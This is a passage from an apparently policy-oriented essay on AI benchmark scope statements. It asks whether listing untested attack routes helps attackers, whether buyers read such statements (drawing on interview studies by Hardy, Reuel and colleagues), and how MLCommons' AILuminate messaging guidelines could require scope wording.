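Scope statements might help attackers as well as buyers. If developers neglect attack routes that do not count towards their ranking, a list of those routes is a rough guide to where defences are weak.

Maple and colleagues suggest asking whether a disclosure merely documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, skill or resources needed to exploit it. By that standard, stating that a benchmark does not test images carries little risk, because the statement identifies no vulnerable product and gives no method of attack. An attacker could learn more by sending an image to a product. A disclosure about a single product is riskier. For example, a bank that announced that nobody had tested its telephone helpline would invite calls from fraudsters. Vendors could share such gaps with buyers in confidence, much as NIST lets companies share details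 of their forgery tests on request.

There appears to be no published evidence on whether attackers use scope statements. Maple and colleagues warn that benchmark findings could point attackers to vulnerable systems, but they do not measure how often this happens. Researchers could check whether attackers used a route more often after a benchmark listed it as untested, though they would have to rule out other causes, such as cheaper tools.

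### Do buyers read scope statements?

No study seems to have measured this either. The closest evidence comes from Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024). In *More than Marketing?*, they interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they used AI benchmarks in research, product development and policy. A low score was more likely to rule a model out than a high score was to get it approved. One software developer had never seen anybody make a critical decision, such as whether to launch a product, because of a benchmark. Another interviewee became nervous when colleagues wanted to launch because of a benchmark score, so some people evidently treat a good score as sufficient.

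These interviewees were cautious, but most were researchers or technical staff, who may know more about the weaknesses of benchmarks than a procurement officer does. Missing scope statements would do less damage if most buyers were as cautious. Hardy and colleagues conclude that benchmarks should be transparent about their scope and goals, but they did not test whether people read such information or change their decisions because of it.

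A scope statement may need to be short. Reuel and colleagues interviewed 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists, and the policy specialists said that people in their field had little time for technical detail. The tool therefore opens with a plain summary of what a benchmark measures, its main caveat and its intended use. Interviewees liked it, but Reuel and colleagues have not yet tested it systematically with users. A simple experiment would be to show procurement staff the same score with and without a scope statement, then ask which attacks they thought the product could withstand.

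Many buyers may see a benchmark score only in an advertisement. MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* require a company that states its grade to name the product, the language and the benchmark's full title and version. They do not require it to mention anything the benchmark left out. MLCommons already controls this wording through its trademark rules, so it could require a few more words, such as "tested with single text messages only".
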